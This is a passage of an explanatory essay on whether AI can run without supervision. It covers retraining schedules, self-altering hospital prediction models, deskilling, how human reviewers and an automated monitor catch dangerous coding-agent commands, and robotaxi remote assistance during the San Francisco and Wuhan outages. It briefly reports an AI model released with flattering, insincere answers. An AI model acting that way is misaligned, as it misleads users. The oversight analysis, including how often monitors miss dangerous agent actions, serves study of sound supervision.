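The same group's larger prototype, an assistant for a software portal called MateriApps, had a fault that its benchmark didn't detect. The portal listed two programs twice, so the assistant's web crawler collected their manuals twice. A cleaning rule treated any passage that appeared under more than one listing as boilerplate and deleted every copy, including all 22 installation pages for one of the programs. The benchmark counted a question about using a program as answered if the assistant retrieved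 any passage about the right program, and 17 passages about this one remained, so the score didn't reveal the loss. The fault was found when a user asked how to install the program.

This supports premise 3, because the warning came from outside the benchmark. But it's weaker evidence for premise 4, since a program that compared the number of pages before and after cleaning would have caught the fault without waiting for a user.

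### When to retrain

With scheduled retraining, engineers fit the model again at fixed intervals whether or not it needs it. A simple calculation gives the best interval. Let each retraining cost $c$, and let the daily cost of the model's errors rise by $d$ for every day since the last one. Retraining every $k$ days then costs an average of $c/k + dk/2$ a day, which is lowest when

$$k^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{d}}.$$

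If retraining costs £2,000 and the daily cost of errors rises by £10 a day, the best interval between retrainings is 20 days. Cutting the cost of retraining to £20 would reduce the interval to two days. The retraining cost $c$ includes computing as well as the work of collecting and cleaning data, testing the new model and putting it into service.

Triggered retraining starts when a monitor detects drift or a fall in accuracy. This avoids retraining when nothing has changed, but it depends on how well the monitor detects problems, and a drift test doesn't include the cost of retraining. Continual retraining updates the model with every new batch of data, or every new case. This keeps the model up to date but leaves engineers little time to test each version before the next one replaces it.

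Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, weigh retraining against staleness in a single total. If a model makes $N$ predictions in each of $T$ periods and each error costs $e$, the total cost is

$$C = eN\left(\alpha r + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{error rate}_t\right),$$

where $r$ is the number of retrainings and $\alpha$ is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. They also prove that the best schedule never includes more than $T - \sqrt{\alpha/L}$ retrainings, where $L$ is the most that one extra period of newer data can change the error rate. With 12 monthly decisions and an $L$ of one percentage point, retraining is never worthwhile if $\alpha$ is above 1.21.

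One of their tests was to predict whether electricity prices in New South Wales would rise or fall:

| Policy | Retrainings at $\alpha = 0.9$ | Accuracy | Retrainings at $\alpha = 0.1$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best schedule, with hindsight | 0 | 66% | 5.6 | 83% |
| Regol and colleagues' forecasting method | 0.1 | 68% | 2.5 | 75% |
| Drift test (ADWIN) | 1.0 | 70% | 1.0 | 70% |
| Fixed interval | 1.0 | 69% | 1.0 | 69% |

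The drift test led to one retraining on average, whatever the cost. That was too many when retraining was expensive and too few when it was cheap. When retraining was expensive, the best policy was not to retrain, even though the model was right only two-thirds of the time. An owner who doesn't update an old model may therefore have made a sensible decision.

The forecasting method predicts how accurate the current model and possible future ones will be, and retrains if retraining is likely to lower the total cost. It had the lowest cost of the practical methods on six of seven datasets, though on some by a very small margin. People don't have to decide each time whether to retrain, but they still have to choose $\alpha$. The method also learns from labelled data, so it doesn't remove the cost of labels.

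### Models that spoil their own labels

Williams and colleagues found that regular retraining improved bed forecasts for the Australian hospital, but they tested their model on past records, so nobody had acted on its forecasts. When people act on a model's forecasts, they change the outcomes it is later retrained on.

Suppose 40% of intensive-care patients with a certain blood result die under normal care. Doctors start treating patients early when a model puts their risk of death above 30%. The model flags the patients with this blood result, and with early treatment only 20% of them die. After retraining on the new records, the model puts their risk at 20%, so doctors return to normal care and 40% die again. The next retraining brings the flag back and the cycle repeats, even though each version of the model fits its training records well.

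Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) named this effect in *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is performative if making it changes the outcome it is about. Let $D(\theta)$ be the distribution of data that results when people use a model with settings $\theta$. Each retraining then chooses

$$\theta_{k+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_k)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big],$$

the settings with the smallest error on data that the previous model helped to produce. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data produced under its own use gives the same model back. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, for suitably well-behaved measures of error, repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model.

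If doctors increase care gradually as predicted risk rises, the intensive-care model's predictions do converge. Suppose that patients have a 40% risk of death without extra care, and that every 10 points of predicted risk leads to extra care that lowers the death rate by 5 points. A prediction of 40% then leads to a death rate of 20%. The retrained model predicts 20%, which leads to a death rate of 30%, and later versions approach 26.7%. Predicted risk then matches the actual death rate, so monitoring would show the model to be perfectly calibrated. But the risk without extra care is still 40%, and a doctor who thinks it is 26.7% may withhold care that the patient needs.

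Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated how doctors' responses to a model's warnings alter the records used to retrain it, in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*. They used records of about 130,000 intensive-care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. They varied how often doctors acted on a warning and how well their action worked. They set their mortality model to catch 90% of deaths. After one retraining on the altered records, its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged, fell by between 9% and 39%.

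Using one model also degraded others. When Vaid and colleagues trained a new model to predict risk of death after doctors had begun using a kidney-injury model, the new model's specificity was 8% to 15% lower. When the simulated hospitals introduced both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. These ranges show that the effect can be large, but they don't predict its size on any particular ward, because they depend on assumptions about doctors' behaviour that a real hospital could rarely check in advance. Naveed and colleagues list the same kind of confounding among the inherent limits of monitoring.

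A model's new labels become more misleading as it helps prevent more deaths. A hospital can reduce the problem by recording which patients the model flagged and what doctors did for them. It could also hide the model's warnings for a few randomly chosen patients to get labels unaffected by them, but some of those patients might die as a result. Automatic retraining on ordinary hospital records includes neither of these steps.

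### How much of this runs without staff

Programs already run the checks, calculate the statistics and send the alarms. The Tokyo catalogue also rebuilds itself daily and publishes only if its checks pass. People mostly choose the thresholds, supply the labels and diagnose the faults. Naveed and colleagues found few studies that focused on automating monitoring, although practitioners call the manual work tedious. Only about 13% of the studies tested their ideas in industry, so there is little evidence of how well automated monitoring works in practice.

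Their review left out language models, for which labelling is partly automatic. Murphy and Underwood report that Microsoft's Brendan Burns told a 2025 conference that the company validates new models for the interface of Azure, its cloud service, by having other language models judge the output and employees click a thumbs-up button if they like it. However, approval is a poor substitute for ground truth. OpenAI once released a model whose answers were overly supportive and insincere, partly because of earlier user feedback.

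Whether the labelling needs people depends on the task. Thermometers can supply the labels for a weather model, so its monitoring and retraining could both run without staff as long as the thermometers stay accurate. A model that reads X-rays has no equivalent instrument. A second model could label most of the images, but Zhang and colleagues' method would still need a small supply of true labels. AI agents may also take over some of the diagnosis. Yoshimi and colleagues made a start on this by using a second agent to look for faults in their catalogue.

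Continual learning would let a model keep learning while in use, so nobody would have to retrain it separately. One long-standing obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network trained on new data loses abilities it learned from older data. Many AI agents leave the model unchanged and save notes for it to read later, but the notes can also go out of date.

Pan and colleagues (2026) discuss self-evolving systems, which turn their experience into lasting changes to the model and can change how they make later improvements. They recommend treating every update as a repair with its own version number, retesting the system afterwards, and having a person confirm any change with serious consequences.

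Frequent updates make it hard to check a model's accuracy between them. If a model updates itself every night, its owner needs about 3,100 labelled cases a day to notice a one-point fall in accuracy before the next update. Weather stations could supply that many, but labelling that many X-rays would take more than 30 radiologists working eight hours a day.

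## Whether human supervisors catch the errors

Those radiologists would be worth hiring only if they noticed the scans that the model had misread. Premise 4 is that only people can supply the missing information and carry out the repairs, but they can restore reliability only if they catch the errors. The argument that AI can't run unattended rests on the unstated assumption that they do. Researchers have measured how often people catch errors, and the rate varies enormously with the task and with how the work reaches them.

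The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained part of the difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). As Li and colleagues summarise it, automation gives operators fewer chances to practise while leaving them the hardest exceptions. Suppose a clerk handles 200 insurance claims a week, ten of them difficult. If the insurer automates the other 190, the clerk no longer sees the ordinary claims that taught her what a normal one looks like. If a better system later handles nine of the ten difficult claims too, she is left with only the hardest claim each week and almost no practice to prepare her for it.

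### Deferring, not looking and losing the skill

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer over one's own evidence. For example, a radiologist who would have noticed a shadow on a scan agrees with a model that labels the scan clear. Complacency is not checking because the machine has usually been right, such as by signing off a scan without opening it. Loss of skill, which doctors call deskilling, means doing worse without the machine than before one started using it.

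People often confuse automation bias, complacency and loss of skill. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* uses "automation bias" as another name for over-reliance and describes deskilling as its possible result. Over-reliance may cause deskilling, but each problem needs its own test. To detect automation bias, an experimenter has to know what the person would have answered alone. To detect complacency, the experimenter has to check whether the person looked at the evidence. Loss of skill can be detected only when the person works without the machine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also distinguishes deferring to AI when it is present from performing worse when it is absent.

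The remedies are different too. More training won't help a superb radiologist who doesn't open the scan.

### Adding a person to the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on people working with AI. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. To compare different kinds of score, it uses Hedges' $g$, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores.

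Combinations of people and AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone. When the people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed the people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

Two of the experiments show how this can happen. They used the same design, the same pool of participants and AI systems of equal accuracy, and differed only in the task. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

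| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Always trusting the right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 | 88 |
| Identifying birds | 81 | 73 | 90 | 95 |

The last column gives the calculated score of somebody who always knew whether to believe the person or the AI, assuming the two made mistakes independently. Both tasks therefore left much room for improvement. People achieved most of that improvement with the birds, but with the hotel reviews they would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule it.

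In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is what most owners mean by putting a human in the loop. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

Most of that AI was older than today's chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Across 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the data may contain mistakes. But the two analyses share almost no studies and reach much the same result, which makes it less likely that extraction errors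 produced it.

These averages are weaker evidence against supervision than they seem. The comparison uses the better of two measured scores, which slightly favours whichever was raised by luck. More importantly, the experiments mostly measure average performance on tasks where mistakes are common, whereas an owner may keep a supervisor to prevent one rare disaster. A supervisor who lowers an agent's accuracy by a percentage point but stops it from emptying the company's bank account is well worth having. Average accuracy doesn't show whether supervisors actually stop such errors.

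### After the AI is switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. One measure of quality is the share of examinations that find an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews Budzyń and colleagues' study of four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting growths in late 2021. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The share that found an adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

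This is what loss of skill would look like, but the comparison wasn't randomised, and the patients in the two periods differed. More of the later patients were men, in whom doctors found adenomas more often. That should have raised the detection rate, so that difference doesn't explain the fall. But the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could matter a great deal, and the number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the season or a longer trend could be responsible, and its search found no other direct evidence of deskilling.

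Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the Polish study, told Scientific American that more studies were needed. He also worked on one that found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the percentage of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

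| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that the inexperienced doctors had neither gained nor lost skill by the final phase. However, three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase, so their individual results are weak evidence.

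The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The 95% confidence interval for the experienced Norwegian doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is close to the fall in the Polish study. The AI also didn't significantly help the Norwegian doctors while they had it, so they would have had little reason to rely on it. There is therefore reason to suspect that routine use of AI can weaken unassisted performance, but there is no good estimate yet of how much or how often.

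For unattended operation, any skill doctors lose by using AI matters mainly when the AI fails. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. A hospital may therefore find more adenomas overall with AI even if its doctors lose some skill. But an owner who relies on the doctor as a backup can't be sure that the doctor is as good as before the AI was introduced.

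### What people do with a coding agent

Everyday supervision is easiest to observe in coding agents, because the software records each time a user approves, refuses or interrupts an action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users by default to approve each action. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%.

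Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.) Anthropic's interpretation is that new users approve every step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The reasons for interrupting partly support this. In 32% of a large sample of interruptions, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, which is the kind of outside information that premise 3 requires. However, Claude classified the reasons, and nobody counted the errors for which users should have interrupted but didn't.

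Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous could run, but the testers didn't know what the study was measuring. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other requests.

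An automated check, which uses a model to review each action, blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session had lasted. The testers had refused only six of the 116 commands it allowed. If a company had used both human review and the automated check, with either able to block a command, it would have caught 89.6% of the commands, just over half a percentage point more than with the automated check alone.

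Anthropic was testing its own product to support its decision to make the automated check the default for new sessions on most plans. The testers had no project of their own to lose, so a developer guarding a real database might pay more attention. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who often criticizes coding-agent security, accepts the main finding and writes that "confirmation fatigue is real." But he notes that the automated check let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wants independent evidence that it resists deliberate attacks. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to systems that customers use.

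In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission requests. That figure doesn't show carelessness by itself, since nearly all the requests may be harmless. A comparison with plans is more revealing, because users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work. Users know better than anyone whether a plan matches what they want, and they review it only once. A permission request requires them to judge whether a line of code is dangerous, and it may be the sixtieth that afternoon. In the terms used earlier, people put much more effort into authorising the work than into operating attention.

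### How a reviewer can add errors

Catching errors isn't enough if the reviewer also spoils correct work. Suppose a reviewer catches and fixes 80% of errors but wrongly changes 2% of correct outputs. If the machine's error rate is $e$, the error rate after review is

$$e' = (1-0.8)\,e + 0.02\,(1-e).$$

At a 5% error rate, 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. The reviewer fixes 40 and leaves 10, but also introduces errors into 19 (2%) of the 950 correct outputs. That leaves 29 errors, so review cuts the error rate from 5% to 2.9%.

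Now suppose the owner buys a better machine with an error rate of 1%. The reviewer fixes eight of the ten errors but spoils about 20 correct outputs, and the error rate rises to about 2.2%. Review has more than doubled it. In general, if a reviewer catches a share $c$ of errors and spoils a share $f$ of correct outputs, review does more good than harm only when

$$e > \frac{f}{c+f}.$$

This reviewer reduces the number of errors only if the machine is wrong more than 2.4% of the time. If a reviewer caught only 13.6% of errors, as the testers did, and still spoiled 2% of correct outputs, the threshold would be 12.8%.

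This gives a simple explanation for the hotel-review result. It also means that a reviewer who helped last year can do harm this year without getting any worse at reviewing. But it treats all errors as equally bad. If the reviewer can only approve or block, wrongly blocking an action may waste a few minutes, while missing an error may lead to the loss of a database. If a missed error does 100 times as much harm as a needless correction, the threshold falls from 2.4% to 0.025%, or one error in 4,000 outputs. It therefore makes sense to review a very reliable agent when it is deleting databases, but very little sense when it is fixing headings.

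The reviewer's catch rate also affects how checks should be scheduled. In Li and colleagues' 100-step example, if each check repairs 80% of errors instead of 99%, the upper limit on the risk of an uncorrected error rises from 3.8% to 56%, even assuming the reviewer never spoils correct work.

### Supervision that works

Defenders of human oversight can reply that these experiments mostly tested badly designed supervision. People who miss errors when they have to approve 60 commands in an afternoon might still catch them under a better design.

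Independence is one thing an owner can design. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, treats it as a measurable property of a pair: whoever does the work and whoever checks it. Let $b(x)$ be the chance that the first makes an error on a case $x$, and $t(x)$ the chance that the second misses it. If they err independently on any given case, the share of cases where an error gets past both is

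$$P_{\text{esc}} = \mathbb{E}[b]\,\mathbb{E}[t] + \mathrm{Cov}(b,t).$$

The covariance between the agent's error rate and the reviewer's miss rate is positive when the same cases are hard for both. Suppose half of the cases are easy, and the agent gets 2% of those and 18% of the hard ones wrong. The reviewer misses 10% of the errors in easy cases and 50% in hard ones. Then 4.6% of all cases go wrong unnoticed. This is more than the 3% you get by multiplying the agent's average error rate (10%) by the reviewer's average miss rate (30%), because the agent makes most of its errors in the hard cases, where the reviewer misses more of them.

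Ghanem notes that a person who sees the machine's answer before forming a view is no longer independent of it. An owner can avoid this by having the reviewer answer first, but the reviewer then has to do the whole job. A radiologist who reads every scan before seeing the model's answer saves no time. Having the reviewer answer first on a random 5% of cases takes much less time. It won't catch most individual errors, but it shows how often the model is wrong, and it gives the reviewer some of the ordinary practice that Bainbridge's operators lost.

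A human reviewer isn't necessarily independent, because people trained alike make similar mistakes. Ghanem cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs, written separately to the same specification, failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Some checks can also be done without people. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, the finalists' systems found 54 of 63 planted software vulnerabilities under a rule that banned human help.

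Planted errors can also measure how well a human reviewer catches mistakes. If an owner plants 200 known errors among the cases and the reviewer catches 160, the catch rate is 80%, give or take about 5.5 percentage points. Ghanem suggests also dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the machine's own errors by the miss rate on planted ones. A ratio above 1 means the reviewer tends to miss the same things the machine misses. Calculating this ratio requires knowing which of the machine's outputs were actually wrong. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, so a good score on them is only a rough guide.

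A reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether code is secure. In a controlled study that Ghanem cites, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to think their code was secure.

Reviewers also need time, and the simplest way to give them more is to have them review fewer actions. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its interface for developers were irreversible. If people reviewed only those, they would see about one action in 125. But something has to identify the irreversible actions correctly. Claude identified them for this estimate, with limited knowledge of what happened afterwards.

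Dividing a task between people and AI may help more than having people review the AI's work. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. That finding is exploratory, and the experiments with divided work may have differed in other ways. But it is consistent with the behaviour of Claude Code's users, who check plans closely and approve commands with little scrutiny.

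Finally, the reviewer's decision has to take effect. In Liu and Xu's example, if a doctor disputes a diagnostic tool's conclusion, the tool must offer a way to change the result, and the hospital must act on the changed result.

Rules that simply require human oversight seldom ensure any of this. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people mostly can't do what such policies require, and that the policies make flawed systems look safe and shift the blame onto whoever signs off. He proposed that agencies should have to show evidence that their form of oversight works before adopting an algorithm. The experiments since then mostly strengthen his case. They also suggest that an agency could gather such evidence fairly easily, since planting errors among real cases takes little more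 than a list of errors.

### What "attended" has to mean

The argument depends on a stricter definition of "attended" than having somebody in the room. A system is attended only while a supervisor receives information that can reveal its errors, examines that information before the damage is irreversible, and can stop or correct the system. The supervisor must also catch a substantial and measured share of the errors and prevent more harm than the supervisor causes.

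The difference this makes shows up directly in how long the system can run. Take again the machine that fails on average once in 1,000 hours, whose owner accepts a 10% risk of an uncorrected failure. If a supervisor immediately corrects a share $c$ of failures, the rate of uncorrected ones falls to $1-c$ of what it was, and the interval grows by a factor of $1/(1-c)$:

| Share of failures caught | Time until the risk reaches 10% |
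|---|---|
| None | 105 hours |
| 5% (testers after 50 requests) | 111 hours |
| 13.6% (testers overall) | 122 hours |
| 80% (the reviewer above) | 527 hours |
| 89% (the automated check) | about 960 hours |

These hours are only an illustration, because the reviewer's 80% catch rate is invented and the other rates are for dangerous commands in one company's study. In this example, a tired supervisor who approves nearly everything gives the owner about six extra hours in more than four days, so the system is supervised in name but runs almost as if it were unattended.

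If an owner removes a supervisor like that and nothing gets worse, that doesn't refute premise 4, because people were hardly helping the system before. Testing the premise requires comparing a system whose supervisors demonstrably catch errors with the same system running alone or supervised by a machine.

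## Driverless taxis and the people who support them

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left driverless taxis standing at junctions, waiting for remote staff who couldn't keep up. The taxis belonged to Waymo, which shares a parent company with Google. Robotaxis are a hard case for the argument that AI can't run unattended, because they have nobody at the wheel but do have people on call day and night.

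SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At Level 3 the system drives, but a person must take over when alerted. At Level 4 the system does all the driving within its operating domain, which may be limited to certain streets, speeds and weather. It must handle its own failures by reaching a "minimal risk condition", which usually means pulling over and stopping. At Level 5 the operating domain is unlimited.

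Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, told the US senator Edward Markey that if nobody answers a lorry's request for help, it should make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Markey had written to seven companies about their remote staff. A Level 4 vehicle can therefore depend on people to finish a trip, as long as it can stop safely without them.

### A request for help, step by step

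Waymo's reply to Markey describes what happens when one of its cars meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle in its lane:

1. The car sends a request for information, sometimes even when its software could confidently proceed.
2. A program passes the request to a free agent with the right certificate. Agents wait in a shared pool and don't watch particular cars.
3. The agent reviews the scene and sends back a fact or a suggested path.
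4. The car keeps control of the driving throughout. In the vast majority of cases, its software settles the question before the agent answers.
5. If advice does arrive, the software checks it against current conditions and can follow, delay or reject it. One car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

Waymo says its support staff answer requests in "a matter of seconds" on average. The simplest requests are to check whether a car is empty or clean. A senior team in the United States deals with collisions, the police and towing.

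Remote assistance differs from remote driving, in which a person steers and brakes from a distance and a video delay can cause a crash. Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but told Senator Markey in February 2026 that it had never used the tool outside training.

Bad advice from a remote agent can do harm even when the software stays in control of the car. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

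### Forty-three cars to one person

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that on 17 February about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent.

The fleet drives about four million miles a week, so if the cars average 15 mph, only about 1,600 of them are on the road at any moment, or 23 per agent. Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since loosened the rule, according to Human Progress.

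| Arrangement | Cars per person | Attention available to each car per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Driver in the car | 1 | 60 minutes |
| One remote driver per car | 1 | 60 minutes |
| China's former rule | 3 | 20 minutes |
| Waymo, cars on the road (estimate) | 23 | 2.6 minutes |
| Waymo, whole fleet | 43 | 1.4 minutes |

A company could call the car "driverless" in every row but the first, even though the human attention available varies more than fortyfold. The ratio is therefore a better measure of attendance than the label.

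The staffing ratio measures how much help is available to the cars, not how much they use. Waymo's cars cover about 340 miles for each hour that an agent is on duty. An agent who took 30 seconds per answer could give 120 answers in that hour, so the cars could be getting anything from almost no help to an answer every three miles.

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff help the cars. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that a raw count of requests would be misleading, since the software resolves most of them itself. That objection is reasonable, but Waymo also withheld how often human input changed a car's driving plan, which Markey had asked for as well.

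The ratio also leaves out most of the people who support the fleet, since Waymo says its remote agents are a relatively small portion of them. Mechanics repair the cars, service specialists get them ready for passengers, and electricians build and maintain the chargers. Professional drivers help validate the technology, and engineers test each software release. People also have to keep the maps current, recalibrate the sensors and fetch cars that break down. Waymo's cars average about 190 miles a day, so most probably return to a charger daily. Even a car that never requests help therefore doesn't go long without some human attention.

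### What the crash rates measure

Waymo told Markey that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. Waymo says in a filing that it compares its crash rates with human benchmarks for surface streets.

This is the company's own calculation, and the comparison isn't quite like for like. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could be hurt, while Waymo now drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). But the empty miles can explain only part of the gap. Even if they had halved the number of serious crashes, Waymo's rate with passengers aboard would still be about 20% of the human rate. Waymo can also suspend its service in bad conditions, when many people still have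 to drive.

The more important limit for unattended operation is that the figure describes cars supported by remote agents, mechanics and software engineers. It is good evidence that the cars and their support staff together cause few serious injuries, but it doesn't show how the cars would do without those people. A crash rate also doesn't count a car that blocks an ambulance without directly harming anyone.

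### The power cut

A power cut that began with a fire at a substation spread to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes requests confirmation that it is safe to go, and the car then waits for a human agent to answer.

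The cars coped for the first few hours. At about 3 pm, Waymo began recalling some of them because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests to support staff rose far above their usual number, answers slowed, and some cars remained stopped at junctions where the traffic lights were out. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

The fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, including some unrelated to dark signals. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority and some news reports described these as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but only 829 were in the area, so they averaged about two stops each. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that same day.

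The stops still did harm. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. Waymo knew of 62 cars that its roadside staff or tow trucks had to retrieve, and two that first responders moved themselves. According to the Transportation Authority, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the power cut.

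Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. The confirmation checks, which Waymo had introduced as a precaution when it had far fewer cars, had made the fleet less reliable, even though they probably made each car safer.

The evening's evidence on premise 4 is mixed. The cars did need outside information, and the service broke down when people couldn't supply it fast enough. But the cars mostly needed one fact, that the power was out across the area, and no person has to confirm that separately at each junction. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out. Waymo's Chinmay Jain explains in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) that cars in such a region no longer have to contact an agent at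 dark signals. However, people discovered the problem and designed the remedy.

### When every car needs help at once

Suppose that 800 cars each need a 30-second answer once an hour, at unrelated times. On average 6.7 agents are busy, and 15 agents are enough about 99.8% of the time.

Suppose the lights go out and every car needs an answer after every six minutes of driving. Fifteen agents can give 1,800 answers an hour, so each car gets one only every 27 minutes. It drives for six of those minutes and waits for about 20. At any moment, about 620 of the 800 cars are standing still. Ten times as many questions raise the wait from almost nothing to about 20 minutes.

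More generally, let $N$ be the number of cars, $p$ the chance that a given car needs an agent at a given moment, and $\rho$ the correlation between any two cars' needs. The number of cars that need an agent has the variance

$$\mathrm{Var} = Np(1-p)\,\big[1 + (N-1)\rho\big].$$

In the example, $p$ is 1/120. If the cars' needs are independent, $\rho$ is zero and the standard deviation is 2.6 cars. If $\rho$ is only 0.01, the standard deviation triples to 7.7.

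Growth makes this problem harder to see. If a company keeps enough agents to cover the average plus three standard deviations, and the cars' needs are independent, then 800 cars require 15 agents (53 cars each) and 8,000 cars require about 91 (88 cars each). On ordinary days, a larger fleet needs fewer people per car. But if the cars' needs have a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation of the number needing help at once is 73 for 8,000 cars, and 91 agents will often be too few. A company that sets its staffing by ordinary days will therefore have fewer spare agents per car as its fleet grows, even though a shared failure can stop more cars.

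Backup systems can fail from the same cause as the cars. In San Francisco, the surge in requests also slowed the hotline that firefighters and dispatchers needed to get the cars moved.

Stopping is also less safe for a fleet than for a single car, since one taxi at the kerb is nearly harmless but dozens at busy junctions are not. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, some robotaxis were blocking others, so Waymo might have had to free particular cars first. That is hard to organise if the support system treats each car as a separate case.

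### Wuhan

On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, froze on the streets of Wuhan. Gioino (2026) reports that some stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours. According to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), police began receiving calls at 8:57 pm, and traffic officials and Apollo Go staff went to the scene. Nobody reported injuries, but Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of other vehicles rear-ending stopped taxis.

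The police gave the cause only as a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). If the fault was in a central system that both the cars and the remote staff depended on, more remote staff wouldn't have helped, and somebody would still have had to go out to the cars. China then suspended new licences for Level 4 vehicles, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026).

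### Safe without help, or working without help

Operators say that their vehicles are safe without remote staff. Zoox, a robotaxi company, told Markey that its cars can operate fully without a connection to its staff and pull over by themselves. Waymo stresses that its agents give advice and that its software does the driving.

Critics reply that the service depends on workers the public seldom hears about. Markey's office argues that if a car is designed to pull over when it loses contact, it is "reliant upon timely information" from a person. The office adds that the car may not always be able to reach a safe place without guidance.

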